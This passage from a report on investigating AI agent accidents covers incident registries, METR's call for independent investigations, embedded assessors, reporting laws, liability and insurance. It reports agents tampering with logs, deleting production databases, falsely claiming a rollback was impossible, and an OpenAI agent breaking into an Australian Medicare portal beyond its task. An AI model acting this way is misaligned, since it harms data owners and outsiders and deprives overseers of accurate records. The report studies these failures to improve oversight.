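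Some of this evidence may no longer exist. Neon typically kept a database's history for up to 7 days. Anthropic, which may have supplied the model, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues. Unless someone extended those periods, both copies were gone by late August 2025, though Replit may have its own. So a company has to preserve records within days of an accident, before it knows whether an investigation will follow. It also has to keep them where the agent can't change them, since Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to tamper with logs in the Hugging Face attack.

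### How reliable are public reports?

Before rebuilding any accidents, Wang and colleagues had AI agents check each of ROGUE-AI's 253 incident records against the most detailed source available, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's own account, with these results:

| Result | Records |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 |
| Contradicted by the sources | 2 |
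| Unconfirmed | 7 |

The agents corrected 30% of the records, usually a number, a date or a model's name. One of the two contradicted records concerned the Swedish television season that an agent supposedly deleted. AI agents had also compiled the records and may have introduced some of the mistakes, so the count may include more than press errors. A confirmed record can still be wrong, because it only has to agree with its best source, and a company or victim may misunderstand what happened.

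Errors in detail affect some conclusions more than others. Miscounting the deleted rows changes the estimated size of the loss but not the explanation of its cause, while recording the wrong model name could lead an investigator to try to reproduce the accident on a model that wasn't involved.

Accurate reports can also omit part of the cause. In 11 of ROGUE-AI's replications, the report omitted a product detail that the harm depended on, and 8 of these reproduced the harm once the researchers restored that detail. In four prompt-injection cases, for example, the product automatically displayed an image that the agent had put in its reply. Loading the image sent private data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Someone with only the report could easily have blamed the model and overlooked the automatic image display.

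### What can a collection of incidents support?

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Every record has a source and a quotation from it. The registry counts harm as realised only if a real person or organisation suffered the consequence, so it classifies the Replit deletion as realised harm and EchoLeak as a demonstration.

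| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| A safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness or threat disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only 184 of the 487 records involved any harm, so treating them all as accidents would overstate the known harm by more than two and a half times. The 92 safety failures are especially useful for designing tests. InjecAgent, a widely used security benchmark, has 1,054 test cases, all involving an attacker's planted instructions. A vendor whose agent passed every one would still not know how it handles a shared database or a misleading state file.

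The registry is much less useful for explaining an accident. Kumar and colleagues could not record the agent's access to tools in any of the 487 cases because the sources did not establish it well enough, and in 390 cases the sources contain no account of how the controls performed. A CAST analysis of a database deletion depends on both kinds of information.

The labels also have weaknesses. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the original labels, so nobody knows how often two people labeling the records separately would agree. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

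### Why there is no accident rate

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of times people used an agent. Incident collections contain only the accidents that somebody noticed and reported, and they do not count uneventful use. On average, the number of reports depends on three quantities:

reported accidents = agent runs × chance of an accident per run × chance that someone reports it

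Wang and colleagues considered 63 incidents from 2025 suitable for replication, and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, an increase from about 5 a month to almost 14. An investigator can't tell from these counts alone whether agents became more dangerous, people used them more, or people reported more of the accidents. Assuming people reported the same share of accidents in both years, the risk per run fell slightly if use tripled, but rose by about 30% if use only doubled.

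Percentages within a collection can mislead in the same way. Among registry records where a generative AI system acted, 8% of those about simple assistants involved realised harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. The gap mostly reflects how the events became public, so it is not strong evidence against autonomy. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 came from disclosed weaknesses or research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, while more than half of the 59 records on autonomous systems came from actual use.

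A single prolific source can also skew the figures. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in that group, none with realised harm. Without the site's records, the overall share with realised harm rises from 24% to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues make no claim about accident rates, and they note that NASA gives a similar warning about its voluntary aviation reporting system. Vendors could come closer to a rate for their own products, because they can probably count the sessions in which an agent could change live data. They would also need a reliable way to learn about every loss.

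### METR's proposal for independent investigations

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

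METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. To explain the behaviour, investigators would look for training runs that had reinforced it. They would also judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

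This would require the ability to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or use the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents with an AI classifier

For a more thorough investigation, METR also suggests removing part of the training data and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. This experiment is a matched control for training, which OpenAI's own account lacks. Full investigations could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

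METR's proposal asks for far more than the outside team got at OpenAI. Redwood Research notes that the company's planned remedies were outside that team's scope. But the proposal concentrates on misbehaving models, and most of the evidence about an accident like Lemkin's is elsewhere. An investigator with full access to Anthropic's training data still could not see Replit's permission checks or Neon's database log.

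### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these assessors could report incidents as well as examine models. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what they should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

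Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

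The first results show how much a company can withhold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and, as far as they allowed, list the important evidence it could not discuss, so that readers would not mistake a censored report for a complete one. Such disclosure would be less satisfactory after an accident, because other companies need the details to find the same weakness in their own products.

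OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo's arrangement is one of the longer ones. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

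The terms for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, are public in more detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models, their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can request redactions, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

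Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, it would have kept most of the findings from being published, because an internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) takes a similar view of the programme as a whole.

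Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for full access on the grounds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo benefits from the access it recommends, but its argument fits the attack, which began in an internal test after OpenAI had missed early warnings.

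These arrangements cover two model developers. Anthropic's assessors could in principle examine the DataTalks.Club deletion, because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product. Neither programme gives anyone access to Replit's harness, Cursor's approval settings or Railway's API.

### The costs of keeping and sharing evidence

The records needed to explain an accident often contain other people's data. A full log of Lemkin's session could include details of the executives in his database, and one from PocketOS could include car-rental bookings. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for incident reports and complete ones for investigators. They also suggest a default storage period that companies extend when an investigation requires it, and longer storage where an agent has access to something valuable, such as a user's bank account.

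Some business customers have contracts under which the model developer stores no inputs or outputs. These contracts protect confidential work, but they can make a thorough investigation impossible. A customer that signs one should keep its own log of the agent's commands.

Logs can also create a security risk. A complete record of the agent's request would have included the PocketOS token, and anyone who obtained that record while the token still worked could have deleted more volumes. Investigators may have to delay publishing a weakness until the vendor has fixed it. Trade secrets justify withholding training methods more than they justify withholding the fact that a command ran without approval.

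The risk of being sued discourages companies from disclosing incidents, even when no secret is involved. Ezell and colleagues warn that companies are unsure what liability they create by recording and sharing incident data. A frank post-mortem can help a customer sue. Even if investigations are confidential, somebody still has to ensure that the public learns the lessons, and regulators with access to the records may lack the expertise to interpret them.

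Some records are much harder to provide than others. Searching a developer's training data is expensive and exposes valuable secrets. The facts most useful for explaining Lemkin's loss are much less sensitive: the text of the db:push script, the times and types of the database commands, and whether the harness checked them. Replit could probably publish these without revealing a customer's records or its own source code.

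## Which laws, insurers and reporting duties apply?

Replit has not published those records, and no AI law in force in July 2025 appears to have required it to. Regulators, courts and insurers are at the top of the control structure, above the vendor and the model developer. They can constrain a vendor before an accident, learn of the accident through mandatory reports, or make somebody pay for the damage. Few current rules would do any of this for a lost business database.

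### Reporting laws written for AI

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | In force since January 2026 |
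| New York RAISE Act | The same developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws would have covered the Replit deletion, even if all four had been in force. The duty in the EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies only to providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring but not general coding agents. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define this category, to 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 73 probably won't apply to any systems until then. Systems already on the market by those dates mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

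Even in a high-risk system, a deleted database might not count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which does not appear to have a final version yet, lists lost patient data and financial transactions as examples of irreversible disruption, but only if nobody can reliably restore them. Lemkin restored his records within two days. The draft also excludes harm caused by users' "unexpected errors". A company could use that exclusion to avoid reporting by attributing the harm to user error, which is how Amazon explained the Kiro interruption.

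Article 73 would help investigators more through the duties that follow a report. The provider must investigate without delay, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the Commission's draft, changes to log files count as such alterations. A rule like this could have preserved the evidence missing in the Replit case.

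The EU's new regulation also gives the AI Office strong powers over AI systems provided by the developer of the underlying model. Claude Code is probably such a system, but an agent that Replit builds on Anthropic's model is not. The AI Office can order a company to keep documents, give access to its system and let officials question its staff. A CAST investigator would want much the same access. But the AI Office has these powers to enforce the AI Act, and deleting a customer's database does not by itself violate the Act.

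California and New York define a reportable "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* show. It is one of the following:

- death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident
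- death or injury after a loss of control over a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Both laws cover intangible property, so a deleted database could qualify, but the loss would have to exceed $1 billion to count. The reporting duty falls on whoever trained the model. A vendor that builds a product on another company's model does not have to report, even though the customer is most likely to contact the vendor. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows these definitions and also requires independent audits.

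These laws do not compensate customers. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but customers cannot sue under its law. Reports in California and New York are exempt from public-records requests, but each state will publish an anonymised annual summary, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

### When a deletion is a data breach

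Data-protection law comes closer to covering a Replit-type loss. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach can include accidental destruction, even if nobody steals the data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

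Executives' names and job details are personal data under the GDPR, even when they come from a business directory. But the law applies to an American company only if it has an establishment in the EU, offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Nothing public shows that Lemkin's app met any of these conditions. Losing a list of business contacts for two days would also pose little risk to the executives on it, so he probably had no duty to notify anyone. American state laws on data breaches mostly cover sensitive information obtained without permission, so a deletion alone rarely triggers them.

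The PocketOS deletion would have been more serious in Europe, because drivers lost their bookings. PocketOS would have had to tell the rental companies without undue delay, and each company would have had to decide whether to notify its data regulator. A regulator would learn from such a notice that records had disappeared and how many people were affected, but it might not learn that an agent had found a stray token, because the form is about the data rather than agents.

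In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting notification to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Regulators would then be notified of fewer short-lived deletions.

### What the contracts leave to the customer

Replit now publishes a "shared responsibility model", a table that assigns each task to the company, the customer or both. Replit takes responsibility for the agent's harness and for backing up Replit-managed databases. Customers are responsible for their prompts, reviewing the agent's code and approving sensitive actions. Replit asks them to treat approval as "a real review, not a click-through".

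That division is reasonable for a professional team, but a customer who cannot read code lacks the means to carry out the responsibility it gives them. Leveson's method is designed to expose this kind of mismatch. It is also unclear who would be responsible for another deletion like Lemkin's. Customers have to lead the response to incidents that originate in their own project, code or data, while Replit handles incidents on its platform. The db:push script belonged to Lemkin's project, but Replit's agent ran it, through Replit's harness, on a database that Replit had set up.

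Replit's terms of service favour customers much less than its division of tasks does. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause from the version dated 3 August 2026 that excludes liability for direct and indirect damages as far as the law permits. Its records of earlier versions describe a cap on liability instead, but one gives the cap as the greater of $100 or a year's fees, and another as $100 or six months' fees. The August version also introduced compulsory arbitration and a waiver of class actions, according to ConductAtlas' *Replit Terms of Service*.

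It is unclear which contract terms applied to Lemkin in July 2025. The only compensation on record is the refund that Masad publicly promised him, which Replit could have chosen not to offer. A customer with a smaller audience would have had to rely on the contract.

Courts and regulators can sometimes override such clauses. ConductAtlas notes that the US ban on deceptive business practices applies even where a contract limits liability, so a regulator could examine whether "the safest place for vibe coding" was a fair description of Replit in July 2025. The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada suggests that if a customer abandoned recoverable data because an agent said rollback was impossible, the agent's false statement would be part of the claim. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, so the statement did him little harm.

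Hosting companies have begun to revise their contracts too. Vercel changed its terms to clarify who is responsible when an AI tool, including one from another company, acts on a customer's account, according to its *Updates to legal terms*, as reposted on a web forum. PocketOS and Railway disagreed over such a case. Clearer terms would help settle who pays, but they wouldn't stop a customer from creating a token that can delete everything.

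### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that come onto the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, in technically difficult cases, presume a defect or a causal link. The maker cannot exclude this liability by contract.

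The directive covers the destruction of data for the first time, but only data that people do not use for professional purposes. Under its preamble, even partly professional use rules out compensation. Someone whose agent erased ten years of family photographs could have a claim, but a freelancer who kept the same photographs in a folder used for client work might not. Lemkin's business contacts and the rental companies' bookings would be outside the directive.

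Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company could not use it to recover its losses. A victim who can restore the data from a backup at no cost may have no financial loss to claim. That rule is sensible for compensation, but it gives vendors no incentive to stop their agents from deleting live data that customers can easily restore.

Businesses are therefore left with contract law and ordinary negligence claims. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties have a contract, so the customer then has to rely on the vendor's terms. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

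### Would insurance have paid?

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. General liability is the basic cover that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and matters such as defamation in advertising when they arise from generative AI.

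These exclusions would have made almost no difference to coverage for a lost database. The standard policy already excluded damage to electronic data and does not treat data as tangible property. The new exclusions matter more if an agent's mistake leads to a fire or an injury, or if a company's chatbot defames someone.

A customer like Crane would turn to cyber insurance, which can pay to restore data and replace lost income. Some policies cover only security breaches, and it is debatable whether an agent commits one when it uses a valid token on its owner's behalf. Policies that also cover system failures or staff mistakes would be more likely to pay. The vendor may have insurance for professional errors, but this covers only what the vendor legally owes, which the terms of service may limit to a few hundred dollars.

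Specialist cover for AI is also available. Armilla sells policies through the Lloyd's market that pay out when an AI product performs worse than it should, and the reinsurer Munich Re has sold performance guarantees for AI since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links cover to AIUC-1, its own standard for agents, which includes both restrictions on unsafe tool calls and outside tests of those restrictions.

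Insurance of this kind could constrain vendors as well as compensate customers. An insurer could refuse cover, or charge more for it, unless a vendor keeps agents away from live data, which no AI law currently requires. Cyber insurers already do something similar when they ask applicants about offline backups, which would have helped both Crane and Grigorev. It is unclear whether insurers commonly require separate development and live databases, because their application forms and policies are mostly private. Insurers also have few past losses to use in calculating how much separating them should lower the premium.

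Lemkin's loss might have been too small to claim under any insurance policy, because a short outage and some wasted hours can easily fall below the deductible.

### The Medicare portal

An accident in Australia shows what happens when only the company running an agent knows about a breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

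| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have been told | 92 |

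OpenAI sent the message to an address for public tip-offs. It wrote that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to disclose the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the breach may have affected three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. The breach strengthened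 the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and if OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The 54 days before discovery would have remained, because OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Closing that gap requires monitoring that detects an agent entering someone else's system during the run.

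Most breach laws require the organisation that holds the data to notify, but Services Australia could not report a break-in it had not noticed. The American state laws place duties on the developer, but this incident would probably not have met their definition, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. A law requiring developers to tell the owner of any outside system their agents had entered would fill this gap. It would not cover Lemkin's case, because his agent had permission to be in his database.

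### What aviation does differently

International aviation rules require the country where an airliner crashes to investigate, and they define the purpose as preventing accidents, not assigning blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, because the two are separate. Operators must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. American law bars the use of the board's own accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The fear that a frank post-mortem will be used in such a lawsuit is one of the fears that keep software companies from publishing one.

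Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that harmed nobody. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though not for a crime or an accident.

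A similar system for agents, with staff who read the reports, might have relayed the April warning from Railway's forum to other customers and to vendors before the PocketOS deletion.

### Should agents have a similar regime?

The main argument against a legal requirement is that market pressure can make vendors improve their products. Replit, Railway and Cursor all changed their products soon after their accidents, without a regulator ordering them to. Customers can leave a vendor that loses their data, and large customers can demand better controls before they sign.

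But these companies acted after embarrassing public posts. The Railway customer from April, who wrote only on a support forum, prompted no such change. Public pressure depends on who loses the data and how many people read about it. It is also weak when the harm falls on outsiders, such as the drivers who arrived to collect rental cars. They had not chosen Cursor, Railway or PocketOS, and most could not have known which of them to avoid.

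The burden is a more serious objection. Agents make small mistakes constantly, whereas airline crashes are rare and easy to recognise. In its draft guidance, the European Commission justifies its focus on serious incidents partly on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. A small vendor might spend more time on forms than on repairing its product. Investigators who understand databases, model training and company management are also scarce. Nobody has shown that full CAST investigations reduce agent accidents.

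An investigating body could still keep the number of investigations small by taking only cases where an agent enters another organisation's systems, as at Medicare and Hugging Face, or where a deletion disrupts people outside the company that used the agent. If the law required reporting, the body would learn of more cases than the public collections contain, so it would need to be free to choose which ones to investigate.

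Confidential reporting would be cheaper and could accept much smaller events, including the overwrite that Lemkin noticed days before his database was deleted. Aviation encourages pilots to report by protecting them from a regulator that can suspend their licences, but most software engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear their employer, a customer's lawyers or breaching a confidentiality agreement, so a reporting system for agents would have to protect them from those.
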